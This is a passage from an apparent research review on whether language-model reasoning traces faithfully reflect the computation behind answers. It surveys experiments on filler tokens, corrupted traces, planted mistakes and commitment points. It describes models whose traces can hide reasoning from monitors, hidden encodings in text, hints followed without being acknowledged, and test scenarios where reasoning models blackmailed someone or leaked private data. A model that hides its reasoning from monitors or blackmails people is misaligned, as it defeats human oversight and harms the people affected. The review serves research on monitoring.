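Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks, one of which was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Models trained with a trace did this task well, while accuracy without a trace was mostly about 20%, no better than chance. Other models learned to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back as input, and they did worse than the models with traces on the three tasks thought to need serial computation. So the benefit wasn't just that the trace gave the models more information to learn from. But the test for the models with traces was somewhat artificial, since it supplied the correct trace and measured whether they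 could predict each token of it.

The theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not find that setting. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't imply that any particular model needs a trace to compute 17 × 24.

### Computation and memory in an agent

An agent, a model that takes a series of actions, could use a trace in two ways. Writing the trace gives the model more computation before its next action, and keeping it gives the model notes for later. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested these separately in *Computation, Not Memory*. They asked two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. The agent sometimes received a message that a particular file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. It could always see the full history of messages and commands,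 so it could work out which files were currently locked.

Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete log files that were still in place broke the rule about locks. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. Writing fresh reasoning reduced the rate by 20.9 percentage points even when the experimenters deleted that reasoning after each turn. Keeping the old reasoning reduced it by only another 0.5 points, which could have been chance.

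Old notes were unreliable because they went out of date. In 75 tests, a note correctly said that a file was unlocked, and a later message announced a switch that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 31 times with its notes in view and 10 times without them. Fresh reasoning made it respond better to the switch, but it still moved the file 21 times with its notes in view.

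Notes did help agents that didn't reason before acting. In episodes twice as long, they also reduced violations from 4.6% to 1.7% for an agent that did reason first. They might help more if the agent couldn't see the whole history. "Memory" in the paper's title refers only to notes kept from earlier turns. Within a turn, the command still depends on the model reading text it has just written, so the result is compatible with the whiteboard analogy.

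Mouseli and Moayedi then checked whether the content of the reasoning mattered. On a set of saved prompts, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of attempts with no reasoning and 6% with its own. Replacing its reasoning with the same number of dots gave a rate of 47%. A correct table of which files were locked reduced the rate only to 32%, so the model seems to have needed the reasoning both to establish the facts and to work out a suitable command from them.

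Another experiment swapped reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning written for the history in which the file was unlocked. In those cases, the model acted on the reasoning even though the history was still there and contradicted it. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly in this test, but swapping had little effect on it in a version where the lock had been switched since the start.

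### When the text is a cause

In the swaps, changing only the trace changed the model's next action, so a trace can affect what a model does next. The argument from serial depth implies that some tasks also require written tokens. If a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps than one pass can perform, an ordinary transformer can't reliably complete it without passing intermediate results through written tokens.

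A trace may be unnecessary. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so, and a model may write out 17 × 20 = 340 from habit when one pass would have been enough. The model may also make no use of a trace it has written, since attention can give the written 340 almost no weight while drawing heavily on the vectors for "17 × 24" or for the friend's 408. Even when a task requires a trace, the necessary information may pass through only a few of its tokens. Some researchers nevertheless argue that a trace is faithful because it takes part in the computation, a stronger claim than that it can affect the answer.

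## Whether taking part in the computation makes a trace a faithful explanation

People who treat a reasoning trace as a true account of the computation often rely on an argument that they leave unstated. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On a hard enough task, the model has to compute its answer through the trace.
2. Whatever the model computes its answer through is part of the process that produced the answer.
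3. People can read the trace.
4. So people who read the trace can see the process that produced the answer.

Jain and colleagues argued that a snippet of the input is a faithful explanation if the predictor receives nothing else. A reasoning model receives the question as well as the trace, so the argument for traces has to be that the model uses the trace because the task is too hard to do without it.

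### The trace as a latent variable

Korbak and colleagues describe a reasoning model's trace as something that can serve as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that comes between the input and the output and that training doesn't grade directly. If q is the question, t a trace and a an answer, then

P(a | q) = Σₜ P(t | q) × P(a | q, t)

The model samples a trace, then samples an answer given the question and that trace. An answer's total probability is a sum over every trace the model could have written. On this view the trace is an intermediate result of the computation, like the numbers in the network's tenth layer, and not a report on it, so it makes little sense to ask whether the trace misreports anything. Barez and colleagues discuss a version of this view in which the trace is useful because "it *is* the forward pass", in a form people can read.

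The formula holds for any model that writes a trace before its answer, even one that ignores the trace. In case B of the multiplication example, the network recalls 408 before it writes anything, so P(a | q, t) is much the same for every t. The argument therefore needs its first premise, which rests on the limited number of dependent steps in one forward pass. That premise does not apply to 17 × 24 or to any other question that a model could answer in one pass.

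Even on hard tasks, the premises establish only that people can read part of the process, but the conclusion is about the whole process. Korbak and colleagues avoid this mistake. They compare the trace to the activity in a single layer, which also represents only part of the process, and they warn that a model could write down harmless reasoning and keep incriminating reasoning out of the text. Barez and colleagues add that a model might use its trace to reach an answer on one prompt but not on another, so they want researchers to assess faithfulness task by task.

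### Thinking out loud

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) compares a trace to a person thinking out loud. The steps people speak feed back into their reasoning, and a listener often, though not always, learns something about how they are reasoning. Chalmers wants a running record of an AI system's beliefs and goals. Most methods of studying a network produce patterns of numbers that a researcher must interpret, but a trace consists of sentences, so it is in a sense "pre-interpreted". It may even include goals and probabilities.

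He still thinks that traces are often unfaithful and probably leave out a great deal. He also considers systems that don't reason in text. Researchers could get such a system to produce a chain of thought, but the chain would play no role in how the system works, and it would be even less clear why it should reflect what happens inside. Taking part in the computation is therefore a modest reason to expect some connection between the text and the computation.

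This comparison has the same limit that Levy and colleagues point out in the related metaphor of a scratchpad. A person's notes supplement their memory, whereas a model has only the text and whatever it can recompute from the text. A model therefore depends on its trace more than a person depends on talking, but this doesn't make the trace more accurate.

### What the Catalan numbers leave out

Levy and colleagues test the argument on a much simpler program, which computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It gets each number by multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the products:

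42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

The program writes each number to a list and needs to read back every number on it to compute the next. Anyone can read the list, but few people would say that "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" explains how the program computed 42.

The list doesn't show which rule produced it, because a different program could write the same list by multiplying the latest number by a suitable factor, such as 14/5 to get from 5 to 14 and 3 to get from 14 to 42. The list may also leave out numbers the program computed. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that works out two numbers at a time and writes only the second, so it would reach 42 after writing only 1 and 5. They use the term "misconception of completeness" for the belief that the text contains the whole computation.

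This example understates real traces a little, because they usually contain operations as well as results. The line "17 × 20 = 340" shows what 340 is supposed to be, but not whether the network recalled or calculated it. A reader who wants to know whether the model added two partial products doesn't need that detail, and Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful trace needn't include every internal calculation. Leaving out the friend's 408 would matter much more.

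The other misconception is that the model and the reader give the text the same meaning. The shifted program writes every number ten too high. It still uses every entry and works, but a reader who takes the entries literally is wrong about every quantity in the computation. Levy and colleagues extend this to words, with the example that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the sentence might encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

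They think that real encodings are probably far more intricate than a fixed shift, and cite research in which language models passed on behavioural traits through hidden signals in training data. That research shows that text can carry information people don't notice, but it falls short of showing that models reason in code. The Catalan programs do show that the argument is invalid, because its three premises are true of the shifted program (if "read" means only that people recognise the numbers) and its conclusion is false. Experiments are needed to find out how often anything similar happens in a language model.

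### Filler tokens

If a trace helps because of its content, replacing it with a row of dots should remove the benefit. Early tests of commercial models supported this, as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with dots before the answer than when they answered immediately.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers could nevertheless learn to use such filler tokens. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a list contained three strings of digits that added up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. It got every problem right with dots before the answer but did badly without them, even after five times as much training. The trace contains only dots, but in the solution that Pfau and colleagues describe, each dot gives the network room to add one pair of strings. The next layer then looks for a third string that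 completes the sum. At the answer position, the network checks whether it found one at any of the dots.

Training the models to use the dots was difficult. It required examples whose written steps were independent of one another, so that the network could do them all at once. Examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning, didn't work.

Larger models have since acquired the ability to benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain was smaller on questions that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, where DeepSeek V3 rose from 21% to 24%. Counting from one upwards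 worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences worked less well. A reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, also benefited when it had to write the filler itself.

Brauer and colleagues examined the networks with the logit lens, which converts internal vectors into the tokens they most resemble. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts correctly, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, the two numbers usually appeared but the sum didn't. They also copied the stored keys and values for the dots from one question into another. On a simpler task with 100 dots, this made the model give the first question's answer 13% of the time, so the information at the dots could affect the answer.

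Barez and colleagues cite filler tokens, such as dots, as indirect evidence that traces do necessary computation. This evidence fits the argument awkwardly, because nobody can read the computation from the tokens. Ordinary sentences also give a network extra positions to compute in, so a model could write a sensible derivation while computing something else at the same positions. Its accuracy would improve whether or not the derivation described the computation.

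Pfau and colleagues point out, however, that filler tokens can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, whereas written intermediate results can. Filler tokens give the network more room for parallel work, but they don't let it carry out an arbitrarily long series of dependent steps. The filler results therefore don't refute the first premise for tasks that need such a series.

Other evidence suggests that content usually matters. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang (2026) sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired shorter traces with longer ones that followed the same plan. The extra tokens made essentially no difference to accuracy for any independently trained reasoning model. Where longer traces did help, the gain was associated with extra checking and validation. In another experiment, Wang replaced every number in the traces with a placeholder. Longer traces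 then helped considerably more than before, but filler of the same length produced none of that benefit. Wang concludes that neither extra computation nor meaning fully explains why traces help.

### Corrupted and invalid traces

A harsher test keeps the form of a trace but destroys its connection to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues ran such a test on transformers they trained from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces listed the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every line the models wrote. For some models, the researchers swapped the training traces between problems, so that each maze was paired with the search steps for a different maze.

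Models trained on correct traces solved 79.9% of mazes of the type used in training, compared with 83.3% for models trained on exchanged traces and 10.0% for models trained without traces. When models trained on a more cave-like type were tested on unfamiliar caves, those trained on correct traces solved 62.1% and those trained on exchanged traces solved 95.4%. None of the traces that the exchanged-trace models produced was valid for its maze.

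Reinforcement learning on the outcome didn't reliably make the traces more valid either. It raised the accuracy of the cave model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the other type of maze, accuracy rose and validity stayed at about 98%.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with artificial word problems, such as counting the organs of all the manatees in a salt marsh. They trained small models on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on harder ones. A model that always answered zero would have scored about 15%, because of the kind of arithmetic the problems use.

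| Traces in training | Correct at 15 operations | At 20 | At 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Here traces from other problems were slightly worse than no trace, the opposite of the maze result, so that result evidently doesn't hold for every task. It isn't clear why the tasks differ. Shuffling turns the start of the trace into a jumble of tokens, and models trained on shuffled traces wrote similar jumbles. With 30% of sentences shuffled, no trace passed the checker, yet accuracy at 15 operations was three times that of a model without traces. The jumble still contained names and numbers, and intact sentences came after it, so the models may have found useful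 values in text that a person could hardly follow.

Puduppully and colleagues also found that, for the models trained only on correct traces, the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no mistakes in their format or arithmetic. The usual fault was a step that used the wrong quantity. In one of their problems, a manatee has 21 salivary glands and a salt marsh has 21 manatees, so a step that adds the manatees instead of the glands would give the right total for the wrong reason. A reader would have to compare the trace with the problem to notice.

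An invalid trace can still be faithful. If the network used the number of manatees, the trace accurately records a mistake that happened to give the right answer, and a corrected version would be less faithful. Puduppully and colleagues state that they didn't measure faithfulness. Their results, like those from the mazes, are instead evidence that a trace can help the model without being a correct derivation of the answer.

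### The case for ordinary meaning

These small models learned invented notations from scratch, so they lacked the "natural language prior", or tendency to use words as people do, that Korbak and colleagues expect commercial models to have learned from human writing. Levy and colleagues suggest that this tendency might last because an elaborate code would either clash with the patterns the model learned from human text or take extra computation. In case D, where the network computes with 357 and 51 but writes 340 and 68, the extra arithmetic has no benefit.

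Brown-Cohen and colleagues distinguish between understanding the information in an intermediate result and understanding the reasoning that generated it. They argue that traces offer both, because models imitate written human reasoning as well as human language. With text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing from left to right, a reader may get one without the other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that training on human text doesn't guarantee that a trace can be understood. Such text reflects facts about the physical world as well as the meanings of words, so a model could in theory learn to extract something other than those meanings from it, though they expect such effects to be negligible.

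Outcome-based reinforcement learning is a more serious worry. It comes after the model has learned from human text and doesn't reward ordinary usage. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which similar training made models drift away from readable English. Valmeekam and colleagues also repeated their maze experiments on Qwen3 8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, and got largely consistent results, though they warn that these are hard to interpret because the model's training data is unknown. Fine-tuning a model on mismatched traces is also unusual, and provides little evidence of what the model would write without it.

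Brauer and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the written steps carry their ordinary meaning. When DeepSeek V3 solved the systems of equations in written steps, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it. When the model wrote dots instead, the values were spread across the positions in much the same order as when the network solved the whole problem in one pass. So the written steps seem to have changed how the computation unfolded, in a way that matched the text. This match is partly to be expected, because a network has to represent a number in some form to write it, and the examples in the prompt had given the model a fixed format for its steps.

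Changing a number in the trace doesn't always reveal a hidden code. Suppose an experimenter changes 340 to 350 in the multiplication example. In case A, where the numbers have their ordinary meaning, the model adds 350 and 68 and gets 418. In case D, 350 stands for 367 and 68 stands for 51, so the model also gets 418. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter would have to look inside the network for signs of 357 where the text has 340, or find a later step where the code and the ordinary meaning give different results.

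Researchers could also check whether the parts of a trace that look important to a reader are the parts that affect the answer. Korbak and colleagues propose comparing the tokens that seem important to an automated reader with those that stand out in an analysis of the network. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines the same question for whole steps, and warns that readable text makes it tempting to assume that apparent and actual importance match. Such tests would be most useful if repeated on one model at several stages of reinforcement learning, when the words in a trace are thought to be at risk of losing their ordinary meaning.

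### An account requested afterwards

Despite its weaknesses, the argument gives a reason to prefer a trace to an explanation that the model writes later. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, so it had no written steps to use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths inside the network. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other worked out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95.

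Anthropic suggests that the model described the school method afterwards because it had learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own internal methods for doing arithmetic, without needing to connect the two.

Suppose the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before its answer. Later forward passes could then have used the 15 and the carried 1 from the text, and the description of carrying would have been roughly right. A trace can become accurate because the model goes on to follow it, whereas an account given afterwards has to match what the model already did. The pass that wrote "6 + 9 = 15" would still have worked in some way the text doesn't describe, possibly by looking up the last digit as before.

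Writing the reasoning before the answer makes a faithful explanation possible but doesn't ensure it. Anthropic compared two problems in which Claude reasoned in writing before answering. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, the network represented the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64, as the text implied. When it required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Their method captures only a fraction of what a network does, so they may have missed it. If the claim was false, it was still available to every later pass of the network, including those that produced the final answer.

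Barez and colleagues suggest a more general reason for such mismatches. A transformer does many things in parallel, but a trace is a single sequence of steps. A network working out 24 ÷ 3 might simultaneously recall the answer, recognise a pattern from the eight times table and do the division. A trace could reasonably describe any one of these, but the explanation would be incomplete, and the model may have no way to determine which mattered most.

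### State and description

Developers might try to train models to write more faithful traces. Levy and colleagues see a possible conflict, because the same tokens would have to both hold the state that the next forward passes require and describe the computation. The best state for a computation might be repetitive, out of order or unreadable, so requiring a tidy English account might remove information that the model needs.

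In the multiplication example the conflict is mild. The model needs 340 and 68, and it can show a reader where they came from with a few extra tokens. If the friend's 408 influenced the answer, a fuller account would also include that. The model can do the calculation without mentioning it, and outcome-based reinforcement learning gives no reward for doing so. If developers also penalise long traces, the extra sentence lowers the model's reward. Korbak and colleagues warn that such penalties could lead a model to skip even important steps.

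A model can write both the numbers it needs and a description of what it is doing, so the conflict is partly a matter of length. The harder problem is that the model would need accurate information about its own computation while carrying it out, which Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently lacked for a two-digit sum. Levy and colleagues leave open whether language can serve both purposes at once.

They also ask whether a trace could serve both as state and as a rationalisation, by which they mean a series of steps that a reader can use to verify the answer. This is a weaker requirement, because the steps only have to be correct. The three lines for 17 × 24 meet it in all four cases, including the one where the model copied 408 from the friend.

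## Causal dependence of the answer on the trace

An answer depends causally on a trace if changing the trace would change the answer. Researchers can test this without deciding whether the trace is a good derivation or an accurate account of the computation. In the multiplication example, they could change a number in one of the three lines, or delete a line, and see whether the model still answers 408.

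### Two paths from the question to the answer

A question can influence an answer by shaping the trace, which then shapes the answer, or directly, when the forward passes that write the answer draw on the question itself. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write these paths as prompt → trace → answer and prompt → answer. In case A, the model computes through the written steps, so the question reaches the answer through 340 and 68. In case B, the network recalls 408 from the question, so the direct path is enough.

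Jia and colleagues require a faithful trace to have three properties. With q for the question, t for the trace and a for the answer, these are:

sufficiency: H(a | t) is low

completeness: I(q; a | t) ≈ 0

necessity: a depends causally on t

H is entropy, here the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading only the trace. I is conditional mutual information, here how much also reading the question would reduce that uncertainty. A trace can be sufficient without being necessary, since the three lines end in 408 whether or not the model used them. Only an experiment can establish necessity, because necessity depends on what the answer would be if the trace were different.

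To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the trace to a separate model and calculate its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two properties, they prevent the answer's tokens from attending to either the question or the trace, and measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers move:

direct effect = D( P(a | q, t) ‖ P(a | t) )

necessity score = D( P(a | q, t) ‖ P(a | q) )

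D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A large direct effect suggests that the trace left out something in the question that mattered to the answer. A large necessity score means that the model answers differently without its trace. These measures closely resemble ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with the trace in place of the selected words. Another pair of measures uses gradients to estimate how much a tiny change to each token's input vector would affect the model's probability of giving its answer, and then divides this sensitivity between the question and the trace.

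To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen3-8B to score as more faithful. It did on the entropy and gradient measures, but the necessity score ranked the models in the opposite order, and they judged that score unreliable. The evidence is thin because, with only two models, a useless measure would get the order right half the time. A model could also disclose a hint's influence while depending very little on its trace, so the necessity score may have been right.

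The masks can also understate the direct effect. They stop the answer's tokens from attending to the question, but the trace's tokens have already attended to it, so the answer's tokens can still retrieve a recalled 408 from the trace's stored vectors. The gradient measures should detect some of this influence, since they follow the answer's sensitivity back to the question's tokens.

None of these measures can reliably distinguish an ordinary calculation from case C, where the model copies the friend's 408 and writes steps to fit. The trace ends in 408, so it is sufficient. Given the trace, the question adds no information about the answer, so the trace is also complete. If the later passes read 340 and 68 from the text, the trace is necessary too. The friend's number reaches the answer through the trace, as the definition requires, but a reader would still be wrong about where the answer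 came from.

How much an answer depends on its trace can change during training. Jia and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right three-quarters of the time. They changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. As ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning continued, changing the hint in the prompt had an increasingly large effect relative to changing it in the trace. This shift didn't occur when they let only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the weight updates.

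### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

The standard trace-editing tests predate reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted a 175-billion-parameter model to think step by step about multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged only four sentences.

In one test, researchers cut off each trace after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately, to see whether it had already reached its conclusion. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

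They also looked for hidden codes by having a model paraphrase the beginning of the trace without seeing the question. If the trace helped because of its exact wording, accuracy should have fallen, but it hardly changed. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose case D, where 340 and 68 stand for other numbers, because a paraphrase would keep the numbers. They also replaced the trace with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, although some later models do benefit from such filler.

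The results of the first two tests varied widely between tasks. In the table, 0 means that the edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean that they changed it more often.

| Task | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy gained from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 points |
| Completing a passage | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
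| Harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 points |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions. The logic questions were unusual because the model's answers depended on its traces but were barely more accurate as a result. Causal dependence therefore doesn't guarantee that a trace is useful, since a model can follow its written reasoning to a wrong answer.

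Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a trace changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, dependence on the trace fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. This is probably because more capable models can answer more questions without writing a trace. Lanham and colleagues were cautious about what this implied for faithfulness because they had no independent knowledge of how the models reasoned.

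### The answer after a planted mistake

Suppose a tester changes the second line of the multiplication trace to "17 × 4 = 78" and lets the model continue. If the model then writes 340 + 78 = 418 and answers 418, its answer depended on the changed line. This is good evidence that the text can influence the model, but weaker evidence that the original 408 came from the original lines, because a model that recalled 408 the first time might still add the numbers in an edited trace.

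An answer of 408 is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the text, or it may have detected the mistake and recomputed the product. If it writes "that should be 68", the tester can see the correction. But the model may also correct the mistake without mentioning it, writing only 340 + 68 = 408 or even 340 + 78 = 408, which is called silent error correction. A model that doesn't use its trace can therefore give the same answer as one that checks it closely.

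The result also depends on how the tester edits the trace. If the original last line remains, the model can copy 408 from it, which is why Lanham and colleagues regenerated everything after the mistake. The tester should also remove the friend's remark, since it gives the model a reason to doubt 418. Even then, an answer of 418 wouldn't rule out case D, because the hidden code gives the same total.

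### Reasoning models that continue a flawed argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, applied this kind of test to reasoning models. They had OpenAI's o3 write a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems, in areas such as mathematics, code, law and scientific paper review. They placed the argument at the start of a model's trace, let the model continue, and compared the result with what it wrote without the argument. They counted only cases where the planted argument opposed the model's usual conclusion.

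*RFEval* defines reasoning as faithful if it meets two conditions. The normal output and the altered one must each be consistent, so that any change of position between the trace, the explanation and the answer comes with a stated reason. The planted argument must also have causal influence, which means that it changes the conclusion of either the trace or the answer. If the planted argument contained 17 × 4 = 78 and concluded 418, the definition would give these verdicts:

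| What the model does next | Consistent? | Causal influence? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for 418 and answers 418 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Argues for 418 but answers 408 without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Works out 408 without mentioning the mistake | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Points out that 17 × 4 is 68 and answers 408 | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The last verdict seems wrong, because a trace can affect the computation without changing the conclusion. The model read the planted text, responded to it openly and gave the right answer, but it fails the condition because its conclusion did not change.

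Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful by this definition, mostly because of inconsistency after the planted argument rather than a lack of influence. On average, 24% of outputs were faithful for code and 28% for mathematics, compared with 70% for legal decisions. Han, Lee and Do suggest that a model has to repair an error to finish a mathematics or code task, which creates more opportunities for silent correction, whereas a legal argument can be defensible on either side. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. Qwen3-32B scored 73% and Qwen3-8B 42%, but gpt-oss-120b scored 28% and gpt-oss-20b 32%.

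Training had a more consistent effect. In two families of 7-billion-parameter models, the researchers compared versions trained on worked examples with versions that then also received reinforcement learning. The faithful share fell from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. Part of this fall may come from better recovery from mistakes, since outcome-based training rewards a model for abandoning a flawed argument whether or not the change appears in the trace.

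### Edits that the model would not have written

Tests like these use edits written by a person or another model. Such an edit may be so unlike what the tested model would write at that point that the model discards it, and the tester then underestimates how much the model uses its own text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared such edits with replacements that the model wrote itself. To get these replacements, they ran the model repeatedly from the same point in a trace and kept the continuations that expressed a chosen idea, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

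One study used scenarios in which reasoning models sometimes blackmailed someone or exposed private information. Adding handwritten sentences to the trace, or sentences from other models or other traces, had almost no effect on how often this happened. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and for some ideas they eliminated the behaviour. So an unchanged answer after a handwritten edit is weak evidence that the trace has no influence. Cutting a trace short is also somewhat artificial, since the model wouldn't normally have stopped there.

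Deleting a step can also mislead because the model may restore it. If a tester removes "17 × 4 = 68", the model may write it again on the next line and answer 408 as before, even though it needed the step. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated traces until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text, and counted the attempts this took. When they replaced each sentence only once, the different types of sentence in the blackmail traces seemed about equally important. When they kept the content out altogether, sentences that formed a plan affected the decision more than statements about self-preservation, which were easy to remove and had almost no effect, although a reader would probably have guessed that self-preservation was the motive.

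Repeated removal doesn't help when the network has a second route to the answer. Suppose the model recalls 408 from the question and also gets it by adding 340 and 68 in the trace. If we remove either the question or the trace, the model still answers 408 from the other, so each route looks unnecessary when tested alone, although the model used both. Jia and colleagues note a similar problem with measures that use a separate reference model. If the reference model can solve the problem from the prompt, the trace will look unnecessary even if the original model relied on it. The planted 78 avoids this by making the two routes disagree, but it shows only which route determines the answer when they conflict, and the model may combine them differently when they agree.

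Moving a trace to a different prompt can better separate the prompt's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint had led a model towards a wrong answer, and for each chose one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the trace's opening sentences into a prompt with no hint, let the model finish, and repeated this with longer and longer openings. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually as they copied more of the trace. Much of the hint's influence therefore came through the text, in small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

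### Where in a trace the answer is settled

An answer may depend on every line of a short trace, but reasoning models can write thousands of tokens, and many of them may come after the answer is fixed. This is a partial form of case B, since only some of the trace comes too late to affect the answer.

Researchers locate the point of commitment in different ways. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, stop the trace after each step, force an answer, and take the first step at which this answer is correct:

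c = min{ k : F(q, first k steps) = correct answer }

F is the answer the model gives when forced to give one. This definition can overstate early commitment, because it would count lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and correct answers that the model later abandoned. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) is stricter and requires the forced answer to be correct at that point and at every later one.

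In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace, using two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The first was to force the model to answer at that point. The second was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal vectors. The third was a monitor, a separate language model that read the text so far and judged whether it indicated a final answer. If the probe and the forced answer predict the final answer long before the monitor does, the model has probably reached its answer before the text shows it. Boppana and colleagues call the text in between performative.

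They found a lot of it on MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly require recall. The probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor reached the same accuracy later. Asked about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through the four options three times, but the probe was over 90% confident in the final answer from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

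Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe improved and how fast the monitor did. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model produced a good deal of performative text even on hard questions. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the answer was generally harder to predict at the start of the trace, which agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding about size.

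They also asked whether a model backtracks only for show. They labelled the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 changed course, reconsidered something or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. This suggests that such steps often reflect real uncertainty, although a twofold difference is much weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in confidence. The timing was also inconsistent, since reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU but to precede them for GPT-OSS.

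Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the moment of commitment by forcing an answer after every sentence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

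i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, this increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer seems to have emerged suddenly. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 usually reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

Many traces contained other confident guesses before the boundary, which the model then revised. After the boundary, the text still contained a lot of hedging and rechecking, but the answer rarely changed. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, because they accompany the process without affecting its result. They tested this on competition mathematics by adding small amounts to some of the numbers in the traces. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95%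 when they altered the same share after it. When they altered half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

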